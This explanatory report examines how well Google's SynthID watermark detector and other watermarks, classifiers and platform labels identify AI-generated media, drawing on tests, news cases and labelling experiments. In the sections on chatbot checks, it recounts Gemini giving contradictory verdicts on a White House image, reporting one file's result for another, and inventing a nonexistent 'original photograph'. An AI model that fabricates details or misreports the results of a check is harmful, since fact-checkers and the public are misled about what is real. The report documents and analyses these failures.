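InvisMark came last of the six in DeepMind's test and first in Meta's. The two companies used different pictures, but InvisMark also scored 98% on Meta's set of ordinary photographs, so differences in the edits more likely explain the change in rank. SynthID-O's lead over its rivals might shrink or grow in a test that someone else designed. Its score is high enough that it could still do well in a moderately harder test, but nobody outside Google has published such a test.

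The portal may also differ from the system in the test. Google's own pictures may carry a different version of the watermark, and Google hasn't disclosed the portal's threshold. A test of the decoder also doesn't cover mistakes elsewhere in a service, such as the mix-up Lead Stories described in *Google Gemini SynthID detector confuses results within same chat* (2026).

### A small outside test of SynthID

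The most direct outside evidence comes from *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026), by Junade Ali of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. Ali tested SynthID through OpenAI's verification page, not Google's portal. Part of GCHQ, the British intelligence agency, funded the work.

Ali collected pictures that people posted on X between 21 and 28 April 2026 and attributed to GPT-Image-2, a new OpenAI image generator. For comparison, Ali used photographs uploaded to Flickr between 2004 and early 2014, before modern image generators existed. OpenAI's page limited the number of checks, so Ali could test only 200 pictures of each kind.

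The page found a SynthID watermark in none of the 200 photographs and in 36 of the 200 AI pictures. The second figure is low mostly because of when the pictures were posted. None of the 145 AI pictures posted before 25 April had a detectable watermark, compared with 36 of the 55 posted from that day on. OpenAI had evidently begun adding the watermark about three and a half weeks before it announced SynthID on 19 May.

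Those 36 out of 55, or 65%, don't give a true positive rate. Some people may have posted pictures they had made a few days earlier, and OpenAI may have introduced the watermark gradually. Ali also had no independent proof of which tool made each picture, because X strips Content Credentials from uploads. But the 36 positives are useful evidence that a SynthID watermark can survive posting on X even though Content Credentials don't.

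The detector raised no false alarms on 200 photographs, which is encouraging, but the sample is too small to give a precise rate. Ali calculates that the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1.83%, or about one in 55. The photographs were also at least 12 years old, so the test didn't cover the heavy automatic processing in current phone cameras.

### How other image watermarks survive ordinary handling

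Most outside studies have tested watermarks whose software is freely available. These studies show which kinds of handling are difficult for watermarks to survive, but their success rates don't apply to SynthID.

The broadest of these is *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, a benchmark from the company Original Pictures Technologies. It covers images, audio and video but does not test SynthID. On 85 images, every watermark that met the benchmark's basic standard survived moderate compression, resizing, slight blurring and brightness changes.

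Cropping damaged the watermarks much more. When the researchers cropped each picture to its central quarter, TrustMark and Video Seal fell to about 50% of bits correct, which is no better than guessing. A lighter setting of Pixel Seal kept 83% correct, and WAM kept 96%. DeepMind had also found TrustMark and Video Seal weak against spatial edits, so the benchmark supports that part of DeepMind's comparison.

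In a separate experiment with TrustMark, the researchers tested 35 edits, including simulated screenshots and re-photographed pictures. Many were harsher than the edits in the main test. The watermark and a fingerprint search, which compares a picture with a database of known originals, together identified only 69% of the altered copies.

False alarms depended heavily on the rule for declaring a match. The researchers tested four versions of each unmarked image, and TrustMark's own detector reported a watermark in at least one version for 5.9% to 15.3% of the images, depending on the model. When the researchers instead required the bits decoded by the same neural network to match a particular expected message, false alarms fell to zero.

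Some watermark bits also changed when the researchers decoded the same files on two kinds of processor, because the computers converted colours slightly differently. Google can limit this problem on the portal because it controls the servers.

Fewer results are available from social networks. *SpecGuard* (2025) describes a research watermark, unrelated to SynthID, whose developers recovered about 99% of its bits after sharing pictures on X, Instagram and Facebook. This result is strong, but it also comes from developers testing their own watermark. The watermark's average detection score was 0.998 after cropping but only 0.687 after rotation.

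### Sound and video

Audio watermarks generally survive ordinary music compression well. In the Original Pictures benchmark, the main version of Meta's AudioSeal kept 99.7% of its bits after MP3 compression at 128 kilobits per second, and another system, WavMark, kept all of its bits.

The researchers tested two versions of the AudioSeal watermark on telephone-quality sound. They converted recordings to 8,000 samples per second, which removes all sound above 4 kilohertz, and then converted them back. The main version kept 99.9% of its bits, but the streaming version kept only 50.5%. The streaming version puts most of its signal between 4 and 6 kilohertz, which the conversion removes. A voice watermark that survives in a podcast may therefore be lost in a phone call.

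*Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday, 2025) tested five recordings watermarked with AudioSeal. The detector found the watermark in all five originals, but in only one after noise was added and in none after the playback speed was changed. Meta's image watermark survived compression and noise in all five pictures, and its video watermark survived nine of ten edits. These samples are small, and five successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 48%.

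Nemecek and colleagues tested only the text version of SynthID, because companies don't release detection scores for the image and video watermarks in their products. Google says it designed its own audio watermark to survive changes in speed, so the watermark may not fail as AudioSeal did.

Playing a sound through a speaker and recording it again is a severe test, because the room and both devices change the signal. *SoK* (2025) reproduced nine audio watermarks for speech and music, and none withstood this kind of physical distortion. Chernin and Fetaya (2026) report in *CRAW* that existing watermarks also fail under noise-removal software and under neural codecs, which compress a recording by having a neural network rebuild the sound. Google hasn't released its audio watermark for others to run, so these results almost certainly concern other systems. They still give reason to doubt a "not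 detected" result for a clip recorded from a loudspeaker.

The benchmark tested video on only six clips, each 2.5 seconds long. At their default strengths, Pixel Seal and Video Seal kept more than 98% of their bits on average after a common form of video compression. But each fell below the benchmark's 95% standard on one clip, Pixel Seal on a running crowd and Video Seal on a shot called "aspen". Doubling the strength fixed both failures but made the marks easier to see.

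Increasing the watermark's strength further made results worse. Video Seal kept all its bits at strength 0.4 but only 95.4% of them at 1.1, because compression damaged the strong pattern and its detector had not been trained at that strength. *COVER* (2026), which proposes a different video watermark, points out that many watermarks are hidden in the fine detail that compression discards. Google has published no comparable figures for SynthID in video or audio.

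### How AI classifiers compare

AI classifiers can examine files that never had a watermark, but recent tests show large errors when the generator is new to them. Ali ran four classifiers on the same 400 pictures as the SynthID check:

| Detector | AI pictures found, out of 200 | Photographs wrongly flagged, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier built on SigLIP2, an image-recognition model | 169 | 38 |
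| Classifier combining SigLIP2 and DINOv2, a second such model | 159 | 22 |
| Community Forensics | 19 | 0 |
| Hive Moderation, a commercial service | 168 | 0 |
| SynthID, through OpenAI's page | 36 | 0 |

Hive clearly did best, but its developers had probably trained it on GPT-Image-2's output, since it identified that model as the most likely source of 117 of the 168 AI pictures it found. The other three classifiers were older than GPT-Image-2. Two of them found most of the AI pictures but also flagged many real photographs.

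A detector can be much less accurate outside its developers' own tests. Community Forensics' developers claimed 89.2% accuracy, but it scored 75% in a later independent benchmark and 53.7% on Ali's full set of 4,000 pictures, where guessing would give 50%. Its scores separated AI pictures from photographs at a much lower threshold than the default, but someone checking a picture from an unknown generator wouldn't know where to set that threshold.

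Results also vary between generators. *Déjà VAE* (2026) presents a classifier that learns only from real photographs. It detected 93.7% of pictures from OpenAI's DALL·E 2 but 62.6% of those from the later DALL·E 3. For those tests, the researchers shrank the comparison photographs to match the AI pictures. When they cropped the photographs instead, the detection rates fell to 78.3% and 26.1%, although the AI pictures were the same.

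A classifier can get a near-perfect score by learning the wrong thing. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), one model scored 0.9999 out of 1 on a standard measure of accuracy, but it had mostly been recognising file formats. When the researchers saved the AI images in the same compressed format as the real ones, the score dropped to 0.7254. If 95% of its positive results had to be correct, the share of AI images the model could find fell from 100% to 34%. Retraining raised the score on the recompressed images to 0.9976.

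Konstantinidou, Karageorgiou and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Challenges of AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild*, also found that classifiers struggled with pictures from major social networks despite performing exceptionally well on controlled collections. New generators add to the problem. *AIGI-26* (2026) assembles pictures from 26 recent systems, 12 of them from 2026, because earlier tests don't adequately measure how classifiers handle current models.

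A watermark detector doesn't need to learn what each new generator's pictures look like, so SynthID can work as soon as a company adds the watermark. If a picture has no watermark, a classifier's uncertain estimate may be the only technical evidence available from the picture itself.

Agreement between different tools can make that estimate more useful. When Ali counted a picture as AI-made if any of the five detectors flagged it, the detectors together found 98% of the AI pictures but wrongly flagged 28% of the photographs. When at least two detectors had to agree, they found 91.5% of the AI pictures and wrongly flagged 2% of the photographs. When at least three had to agree, they found 69% of the AI pictures and wrongly flagged none of the 200 photographs.

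## Tests and news cases from real use

In 2026, journalists used SynthID to expose several widely shared fakes, but they also found that Google's Gemini chatbot gave contradictory answers about the watermark. Systematic outside tests of the public checkers are rare. In the best-known test, Meta's checker missed more than half of Meta's own AI pictures after reporters cropped them.

### How cropping defeated Meta's checker

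Meta previewed its public checker in July 2026, in the same week as its image generator, Muse Image. The Next Web's *Meta’s AI detector can’t catch its own cropped fakes* reports that Meta promised the checker could spot anything the generator made, even after editing. Reuters tested this within days on 40 pictures it generated with Muse Image. According to Hiru News' *Meta’s AI detector fails on cropped AI images* (2026), which carried the Reuters story, the checker verified all the originals but failed to verify 22 (55%) after cropping. GDN Online, which also carried the story, adds that Reuters cropped the pictures to about one-third to one-half of their original size.

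Meta replied that the tool was a preview. According to EBU Spotlight, the company said it had designed the watermark to survive common edits, but that a heavy crop could remove the signal. Cropping a picture to a third of its size is heavy, but also ordinary. For example, cropping a widescreen picture to an upright one for a phone, while keeping its full height, leaves just under a third of it.

With only 40 pictures, the true miss rate for crops like these could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 70%. Even at 40%, a negative result for a cropped picture would be very weak evidence.

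Meta's checker may have had more trouble aligning its pattern with the cropped images than with the loss of pixels. In the simple 400 by 400 pixel watermark described earlier, a third of the picture would still give a signal almost six times the typical error, as long as the software could line up its pattern with that third. Siwei Lyu had not evaluated Meta's tool, but he told Reuters that the damage from cropping or compression depends on the watermark's design (University at Buffalo, *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own*, 2026). The 55% figure for Meta's Content Seal therefore can't be applied to SynthID. SynthID did far better on crops in a laboratory test, though DeepMind ran that test itself.

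Other companies' detectors make mistakes too. In August 2026, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, and the human rights group WITNESS looked for public detectors from 13 companies and ran 243 tests. Of the companies with a dedicated detector, only one had a tool that recognised all the images from its own generator. The others' tools each missed at least one image, though some may have caught nearly all of them.

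### Labels on social networks

Most people see AI pictures in a feed and never upload them to a checker. A social network could read the hidden marks when someone posts a file and then show a label, but two audits by Indicator found that the big networks did this inconsistently.

For the first audit, in October 2025, Indicator published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on five networks over three weeks. The networks correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third. For the second, in March 2026, Indicator made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on the same five networks:

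| Network | AI posts labelled, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About a third |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 (14%) |

Every network except Instagram had improved since October. Whether a post got a label depended on the network, the tool that made the file and the device used to upload it.

LinkedIn and Pinterest reached the same score in different ways. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, explains that LinkedIn recognised all the content from Google and OpenAI but none from Meta. Pinterest recognised OpenAI's Content Credentials and a separate metadata tag on Meta's files, but missed Google's credentials, which follow a different version of the C2PA standard. The same Gemini picture could therefore be labelled on LinkedIn but not on Pinterest.

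The Washington Post ran a smaller test in 2025, uploading an AI-made video to several networks. According to the article's text in the AI Incident Database, none of the networks kept the video's Content Credentials or let users see them. Only YouTube disclosed anything, and viewers had to click into the video's description to find the words "Altered or synthetic content".

These tests mainly measure how networks handle metadata, so they give no accuracy figure for SynthID. They do show why someone might need the portal, because a missing label on Instagram is almost no evidence that a picture is genuine.

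### First tests of the portal

In *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*, Novak (2026) describes testing the portal on the day it opened. The test picture came from Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, and showed Donald Trump and the Texas politician Ken Paxton on a golf course with Grimace, a McDonald's mascot. Grok's maker isn't a SynthID partner, and the portal correctly reported that it had not detected the watermark.

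The full message was more informative than "not detected". According to the message, it was "unlikely that this media was made with AI from a SynthID partner". It also repeated the FAQ's warning that the file might come from a model without SynthID. The message, as Novak quotes it, leaves out the FAQ's other explanation, damage to the watermark. "Unlikely" may therefore be too confident for a picture that someone has cropped, filtered and re-saved several times.

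Before the public launch, EBU Spotlight's journalists photographed a screen showing a Google AI picture, and SynthID failed to detect the watermark in the photograph. Photographing a screen changes the picture's angle, colours and resolution at once, and anyone with a second phone can do it in seconds.

The most troubling finding about the portal is that it may have given false positives for five pictures in Full Fact's October investigation. The politicians who posted them denied using AI, but they could be sincerely mistaken, because an aide or a photo app may have retouched the pictures first. Full Fact's headline appropriately describes the images as only "apparently real".

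None of these checks gives an error rate for the portal. Novak used a Grok picture to test its coverage, and Full Fact investigated pictures that had already attracted attention. News stories can't give an error rate either, because reporters have little reason to write about a check that worked on a picture nobody cared about. At a million checks a day, roughly what Google's other products handle, an error rate of one in 10,000 would mean about 100 mistakes a day, and one in a million would mean about one. Reporters have documented only a handful of failures, which would fit either rate. Even one documented failure proves that the failure can happen, which is enough reason for a newsroom not to publish based on a single result.

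### Fakes that SynthID helped to expose

A fake picture of Senator Mitch McConnell that spread on Reddit and X showed him in a hospital bed, distressed and surrounded by tubes. McConnell had gone to hospital after an emergency call on 14 June 2026 and had hardly appeared in public since. Сизов (2026), in *Система детектора дипфейків Google використана для розвінчання містифікації Макконнелла*, reports that Snopes debunked the picture in July after a check found a SynthID watermark.

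The SynthID watermark in a viral deepfake of McConnell survived after people passed the picture from one network to another as screenshots. eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026) calls the case an unusual real-world demonstration. The case is good evidence that the watermark can survive this kind of sharing, but one picture isn't enough to tell how often it does.

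The check of a crowd picture by the charity Full Fact is an even clearer success, because it had two independent pieces of evidence. People claimed that the picture showed the Unite the Kingdom march on 16 May. *Image of crowd doesn’t show last weekend’s Unite the Kingdom march* reports that the image contained a Google SynthID watermark and had been online since at least February. Others had said it showed a Shakira concert at Copacabana Beach, but that took place on 2 May, which was also after the image appeared online.

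The date alone disproved both claims, so Full Fact would have reached the same verdict if the watermark had been missing or the detector had made a mistake. The watermark indicated that the picture probably matched neither event because Google's AI had made or edited it.

The result can also depend on which checker someone uses. Full Fact's *AI image of Shabana Mahmood wearing keffiyeh headscarf circulating online* (2026) found a SynthID watermark from OpenAI's tools in a picture that appeared to show Britain's home secretary wearing a keffiyeh as a hijab. Full Fact published the check on 4 September, a month before the portal opened to everyone. A reader who tried to confirm the finding in Gemini, which detects only Google's watermarks, could have got a negative result and wrongly concluded that Full Fact was mistaken.

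Lead Stories' *FAKE 'Maui Sunset' Photo Shows Clinton, Obama And Epstein Together* (2026) shows what a fact-checker can add to a positive result. The picture, posted on X, appeared to show Bill Clinton, Barack Obama and Jeffrey Epstein together. An online tool reported that Google AI had "made or edited" it. Since it could still have been a retouched photograph, Lead Stories also looked for an authentic version and for reports from established news outlets, and found neither. A failed search doesn't prove that no original exists, but a real photograph of two former presidents with Epstein would almost certainly have made news.

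### The White House picture

The longest-running dispute over a SynthID result began on 22 January 2026, when the White House posted a picture on X of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a Minnesota civil rights activist, appearing to sob during her arrest. About half an hour earlier, Kristi Noem, the homeland security secretary, had posted an image of the same scene in which Levy Armstrong looked composed.

In *White House Doctored Photo With AI* (2026), The Intercept reported uploading three files to Gemini and asking it to check them for SynthID: the White House picture, a cropped and re-encoded copy of it, and Noem's version. Gemini responded that, based on the SynthID results, Google AI had probably generated or modified all or part of the first two files, and that Noem's version appeared to be the original.

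A few hours later, a Google spokesperson said the company couldn't reproduce the result and asked for the files. The Intercept supplied them and repeated the check twice. The Intercept's *Google’s AI Detection Tool Can’t Decide* (2026) sets out the three answers:

| Check | Did Gemini mention SynthID? | Gemini's answer about the White House picture |
|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Google AI probably made or modified all or part of it |
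| Second | No | It is an authentic photograph |
| Third | Yes | Google AI did not make it, but another company's AI might have |

The second answer was wrong regardless of what a watermark check would have found, because the picture was doctored. Gemini also described Levy Armstrong as stoic, which matched Noem's version, not the one being checked. The first and third answers contradict each other, and the public has no way to tell which was right. Either the third check missed a watermark, or the first answer was a false alarm from the detector or from the chatbot reporting its result.

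Google spokesperson Katelin Jabbari told The Intercept, "We’re trying to understand the discrepancy." She repeatedly asked whether its reporters could reproduce the first result, because nobody at Google had been able to. The Intercept had not kept the exact wording of its first question, which made the problem harder to investigate. After more questions, Jabbari said she had nothing further to offer. The Intercept changed its article and headline to reflect the conflicting answers.

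The evidence that someone had altered the picture was independent of Gemini. Levy Armstrong's lawyer, Jordan Kushner, had watched the arrest and said she wasn't crying. Levy Armstrong released her own video of the arrest the next day, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2026). When asked about the alteration, the White House pointed to a spokesperson's post that said, "The memes will continue."

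According to a passage quoted in *Beware*, a commentary on the case, The New York Times ran both pictures through a different kind of detector, Resemble.AI, which classified Noem's as real and found signs of manipulation in the White House's. The Times then asked both Gemini and Grok to alter Noem's photograph and got pictures almost identical to the White House version. Since either tool could have produced that version, its appearance can't show which one the White House used. A reliable SynthID result could have helped identify the tool.

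### A photograph brightened with ChatGPT

After the US elections of 3 November 2026, the detector appears to have been right about a photograph, but people disagreed about what its result meant. Olivia Reingold, a reporter for The Free Press, posted the photograph on X. She said she had taken it on election night at a Democratic gathering in Michigan for Abdul El-Sayed, who had just won a Senate seat. It showed a woman's feet, designer shoes and a Chanel handbag.

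In *AI汚泥の氾濫は米中間選挙を動かしたのか*, Furuta (2026) draws on Indicator's reporting to summarise what happened next. A fashion journalist at Vanity Fair noticed that the bag didn't match any real Chanel model and that the Valentino shoes were an odd shape. Another journalist ran the picture through AI detectors and accused Reingold of posting an AI-made image without saying so. SynthID Detector reported that OpenAI's tools had made or edited the picture, and Pangram, an AI classifier, also reported that AI had generated or edited it.

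Reingold replied that she had used ChatGPT only to brighten and sharpen the photograph and had not changed any people or objects. Raw Story's *'Most loyal' Bari Weiss soldier humiliated as AI-altered El-Sayed smear goes viral* (2026) dates her acknowledgement to Thursday, 5 November.

Both sides were partly right. Craig Silverman of Indicator compared the original with the edited version and found that ChatGPT had distorted the picture as well as brightening and sharpening it. He argued that journalists shouldn't edit news photographs with ChatGPT, but questioned whether "AI-generated" was an accurate label for this one. Aric Toler of The New York Times pointed out that supposedly harmless AI edits can add artificial texture to skin and backgrounds and change the objects in a picture.

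This is a risk with any image generator. A generator may redraw the scene and fill in plausible details, whereas a brightness slider applies a fixed rule to the existing pixels. A generator that redraws a blurry handbag can produce one that Chanel never made. The strange bag was a good reason to suspect AI, but it didn't show that the event or the woman was invented. The original photograph could settle whether they were.

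Press descriptions of the picture varied. Raw Story called it "AI-altered", and The A.V. Club's *Free Press journalist unashamedly admits she "sharpened" anti-El-Sayed photo with ChatGPT* quoted Reingold's own word. Columbia Journalism Review's *Laurels and Darts* (2026) called it "AI-generated". The portal's wording, "made or edited", fits all three descriptions. The portal also named OpenAI, which matched Reingold's later account.

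### A chatbot's answer and a direct check

Someone who uploads a file to the portal gets the watermark software's result in standard wording. In Gemini, a language model has to recognise that the question calls for a check, send the right file to the detector, match the result to that file and write an answer. It may also add its own interpretation of the picture or information from the web.

Each of these steps can go wrong. In The Intercept's second check, Gemini apparently answered without using the SynthID result. Schenk, a co-founder of Lead Stories, found an error at the matching step in July 2026. He used Gemini to make a picture and a short video of a confused-looking robot, then photographed and filmed a confused-looking colleague. In four chats, he uploaded one file, asked about the watermark, then uploaded a second file and asked again. Two chats began with a real file and two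 with an AI-generated one.

In all four cases, Gemini repeated the first file's result for the second, so it wrongly cleared the two AI files that came second and wrongly flagged the two real ones. Schenk's colleagues got the same pattern with other files, even when they mixed images and video. Google told Lead Stories on 16 July that it had released a fix worldwide, and the outlet's own tests appeared to confirm it. Schenk's small experiment was enough to establish the fault because the error was consistent, but it couldn't show how many people had received wrong answers.

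The same fault doesn't explain the White House case well, because Gemini gave different verdicts on files in the first check, and its later answers reversed the first verdict instead of repeating it.

In Novak's test, the error came in the final step, when Gemini wrote its answer. Gemini correctly identified its own version of the golf picture as AI-made or AI-edited, but added that the "original photograph" was taken at a Florida golf club in March 2024 and showed the same scene without the mascot. Novak could find no such photograph. When he asked for it, Gemini linked to a picture of Trump and Paxton shaking hands. A reader who trusted the whole answer would have believed the meeting on the golf course was real.

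The way people phrase the question may make this worse. Google's help page suggests questions such as "Is this AI-generated?" and "Is this a real video?" A watermark check can't fully answer either, so the chatbot has to go beyond the check's result or say that it can't tell.

Chatbots judge pictures poorly when they don't check for a watermark. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, describes tests that the Brennan Center, a US policy institute, ran between February and August 2026. Most of the chatbots couldn't identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made it themselves. Full Fact recorded 39 major errors in the first five months of its trial. In one of these errors, most of the models it tested labelled an AI-made picture of a Ryanair cabin window as real.

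Chatbots also make mistakes about genuine photographs. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested seven chatbots on ten pictures by professional photojournalists, asking whether each was real, who took it, and where and when. Columbia Journalism Review reports that such tools often answer these questions incorrectly. The test used older models, including GPT-5 Thinking, so current ones may do better.

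The portal removes the errors that the language model introduces but keeps those of the watermark system:

| Problem | Example | Can the portal avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot answers without a watermark result | Second check of the White House picture | Yes |
| The chatbot reports one file's result for another | Schenk's robot and colleague | Yes, if the user checks one file at a time |
| The chatbot adds false details | The "original" golf photograph | Yes |
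| The checker ignores a partner's watermark | The Mahmood picture in Gemini | Yes, for the partners it supports |
| The picture never had a SynthID watermark | Novak's Grok picture | No |
| Someone has damaged the watermark | EBU Spotlight's photograph of a screen | No |
| A minor edit and an invented scene get the same result | Reingold's photograph | No |
| The detector may flag a picture no AI has touched | Full Fact's five images | No |

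Gemini has some advantages, since it also reads Content Credentials and can help look for an earlier version of a picture. In its first answer to The Intercept, it correctly identified Noem's photograph as the likely original. Someone checking files with Gemini should start a new chat for each one, ask specifically about SynthID and save both the question and the answer. If the answer doesn't mention a SynthID result, Gemini may not have run the check.

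## How people use checks and respond to AI labels

People run more than a million SynthID checks a day in Google's products, but no published study has measured how SynthID Detector changes what its users believe or share. The closest evidence comes from experiments on AI labels, which tell viewers that AI made a picture or text. Labels made people slightly less likely to believe false posts, but also less likely to believe true ones. Results conflict on whether posts without a label become more convincing.

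### A million checks a day

People ran 50 million checks in the about six months between the feature's launch in the Gemini app and May 2026, according to Google figures in 9to5Google's *Google is adding AI detection for photos, videos, and audio*. That is an average of a little under 300,000 a day.

By October, Kohli put the number at more than a million a day. This figure also covers Search and Chrome, so some of the growth must come from Google offering checks in more places. Indicator reported in May that people could now also check files through Lens, AI Mode and Circle to Search, three of Google's search features.

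Over the same months, Google's tools marked about 570 million new images and videos a day, or roughly 570 for every check. Most of those files probably never reached anyone who had a reason to doubt them, so this ratio doesn't show how often people check suspicious pictures.

The count doesn't show how many people use the checks either. A million checks could come from a million people making one each, or from 100,000 making ten each. Some users may be reporters, and others may be testing the tool on pictures they have just generated.

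Google hasn't said what share of checks find a watermark. Even that figure would be hard to interpret, because a low share could mean that people mostly check real photographs or mostly check fakes from tools that don't add SynthID.

The counts also don't measure what people do after a check. Someone who gets a positive result might delete a post, warn a friend or share the picture anyway because it is funny. Researchers could study this by giving participants a mix of marked and unmarked files, letting a random half of the participants use the portal, and comparing what the two groups believe and share.

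### Recognising AI media without help

People who don't run a check have to rely on their own judgement, which is often poor. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which people struggled to tell whether images, audio and video were made by AI. Teenagers interviewed for *Adolescents' Experiences of Social Media Content Types and Wellbeing* described having the same problem when scrolling quickly. One 16-year-old said that "sometimes it takes you a minute to realise that that's not real". These are the teenagers' own impressions, so they don't give an error rate.

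People also suspect AI where there is none. In the survey for *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, one group saw a label on every AI image and on nothing else. Afterwards, 67% mistakenly said they had noticed AI images without a label, and 49% mistakenly said they had seen human-made images labelled as AI. The questions may have prompted these answers, but the results still suggest that suspicion is a weak guide to which files need checking.

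AI-generated text is no easier to recognize. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports that most participants were not confident that they could tell whether a person or AI had written an article. Participants who saw no labels rated ChatGPT's headlines as slightly more accurate than journalists' headlines for the same stories.

*That's another doom I haven't thought about* cites two studies in which general warnings about deepfakes made viewers more sceptical of every video, including real ones, because they couldn't tell which were fake. A label on a particular file should work better because viewers then know which one to doubt.

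### How researchers tested labels

Three research teams have tested this with large online samples:

| Study | Participants | What each person saw | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wittenberg and colleagues | 7,579 in the US, in two experiments | One post with a misleading AI image | A small banner below the image, in several wordings |
| Altay and Gilardi | 4,976 in the US and UK, in two experiments | 16 or 10 headlines, some true and some false | A note that AI had generated the text |
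| *That's another doom I haven't thought about* | 1,354 in the US and EU | 24 posts with images, half of them making true claims | "AI-Generated" in a corner of the image |

In all three studies, the researchers randomly chose who saw labels, so the groups they compared differed only in that respect. Wittenberg and colleagues also gave participants unrelated tasks between showing them a post and asking whether they believed its claim, such as that Joe Biden had converted to Buddhism. They could therefore detect only effects that lasted at least a few minutes.

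The third study separated how an image was made from whether the post's claim was true. Each person saw six posts for each combination of true or false claim and AI or human-made image. One group saw no labels and another saw correct labels. In a third group, a third of the posts were mislabeled, so some AI images had no label and some human-made images had one.

### Belief in false posts

Labels slightly reduce belief in false posts. In the experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues, labels of all kinds taken together lowered belief by 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second. The standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary. If the answers followed a bell curve, a drop of 0.21 would move a typical viewer from the 50th percentile of the unlabelled group to about the 42nd.

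The wording of a label affected how much it lowered belief. In the first experiment, a plain "AI-Generated" label lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, about half as much as a "Manipulated" label (0.27). In the second, a label saying that the image was AI-generated and could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations.

Altay and Gilardi found a larger gap. An AI label lowered a headline's perceived accuracy and people's willingness to share it by 2.66 percentage points on average, compared with 9.33 for a label saying the headline was false. People evidently treat "AI-generated" as a reason for some doubt, but as much weaker evidence than a fact-checker's verdict. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, participants correctly rejected false claims with AI images 84.9% of the time when the image was labeled and 82.1% when it wasn't.

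Labels that mentioned only AI had no measurable effect on whether people said they would share a post, and didn't make them say they were more likely to look for further information about it. The second result is relevant to SynthID Detector because it suggests that labels don't prompt viewers to investigate. However, participants were predicting their own behaviour, and the experiments took place in late 2023, when AI images were less familiar.

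### Belief in true posts

AI labels lower belief in true claims, though ideally they would only tell people how a file was made. In Altay and Gilardi's study, labels lowered ratings of true headlines about as much as ratings of false ones. Ratings fell by a similar amount when the researchers put an AI label on headlines that people had written. A false alarm from a watermark detector could harm an honest photographer in the same way.

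Their second experiment helps to explain why. Some participants read that AI had only improved an article's clarity and style, and for them the label had no measurable effect. Others read that AI had chosen the topic and written everything, and they rated the headlines lower. People who got no explanation reacted like the second group, so they seem to have assumed that AI did all the work.

If people read the portal's phrase "made or edited" the way they read the headline labels, many will assume the whole picture is fake. Google could reduce this problem by explaining the phrase beside the result, since a short definition changed people's reactions in the experiment.

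The pattern was similar for images. Participants were suspicious of whatever they saw, even without labels. The coefficients in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* imply that a typical participant believed about 45% of true claims with AI images without labels, and about 40% in the groups that saw labels.

The researchers also measured how well people separated true claims from false ones, using a score called d′:

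d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of true claims a person believes, F is the share of false claims they believe, and z converts each share into a position on a bell curve. Someone who believes both kinds equally often scores 0. Someone who believes 41% of true claims and 24% of false ones, close to the average here, scores about 0.48. The average was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. That drop is tiny and only just statistically significant, but labels are meant to raise the score by helping people judge what is true.

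These studies recruited people who sign up for paid surveys, who may not react like everyone else. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) addressed this by using a probability sample, which better represents UK adults. Half the participants read a text labelled as AI-generated, and half read it without a label. The label again lowered perceived accuracy and had limited other effects.

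*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* describes an experiment with Airbnb hosts' profiles, all written by people. Telling participants that AI had written a profile lowered their trust in it only if they believed they were seeing a mixture of AI-written and human-written profiles. Social media feeds mix AI and human content, so labels may lower trust more there.

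### What people infer from a missing label

If viewers expect AI images to carry a label, they may trust images without one more than they should. The evidence for this is mixed. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, people who saw labels on some posts became worse at rejecting false claims illustrated with human-made images, most of which had no label. An old photograph with a false caption is one example of such a post. The study's coefficients imply that accuracy on these posts fell from about 72% to 69%.

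Altay and Gilardi found no significant effect on unlabelled headlines in either experiment, but their results don't rule out a small one. In the second experiment, the plausible range for the effect ran from a fall of 0.04 points to a rise of 0.11 on a six-point scale, and the AI label itself lowered ratings by only 0.11. People may also respond differently to pictures than to text, because they tend to treat a photograph as evidence that something happened.

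Missing labels also make the remaining labels less useful. By the same calculation from the image study's coefficients, correct labelling raised the odds that participants would reject a false claim with an AI image by nearly half. In the group where a third of the labelling was wrong, almost all of that gain disappeared. Participants kept relying on the labels even though many said they had noticed errors.

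Watermarks will leave gaps of this kind for years, so it would help if people learned what a missing mark means. But *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* reports that, in research on fact-checkers' warnings, unlabelled items still gained credibility after researchers had explained the labelling policy to participants. An FAQ that few people open is unlikely to work better than those explanations.

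### Why a check differs from a label

A label reaches everyone who sees a post, while a check helps only people who already have doubts and are willing to sign in and upload the file.

If a million people saw a false post with an AI image, then at the rates in the image study, about 179,000 would believe it without a label and about 151,000 with one, a difference of 28,000. Private checks would achieve the same reduction only if about one in six of the 179,000 became suspicious, ran a check, got a positive result and accepted it. That seems unlikely for people scrolling through a feed.

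The comparison somewhat favors labels, because participants in the survey had to look at every post and judge it. People on a real social network can miss a label altogether, whereas someone who asks for a check is certain to look at the answer. Even in the experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues, where participants saw only one post, some said they had overlooked the label at first.

The result of a check can also reach many people if the person who runs it publishes it. Snopes did this with the McConnell picture. A fact-checker's article or a reply under a viral post could do more good than thousands of private checks. This may be the portal's most useful role, but the effect depends on how many people see the correction and how soon.

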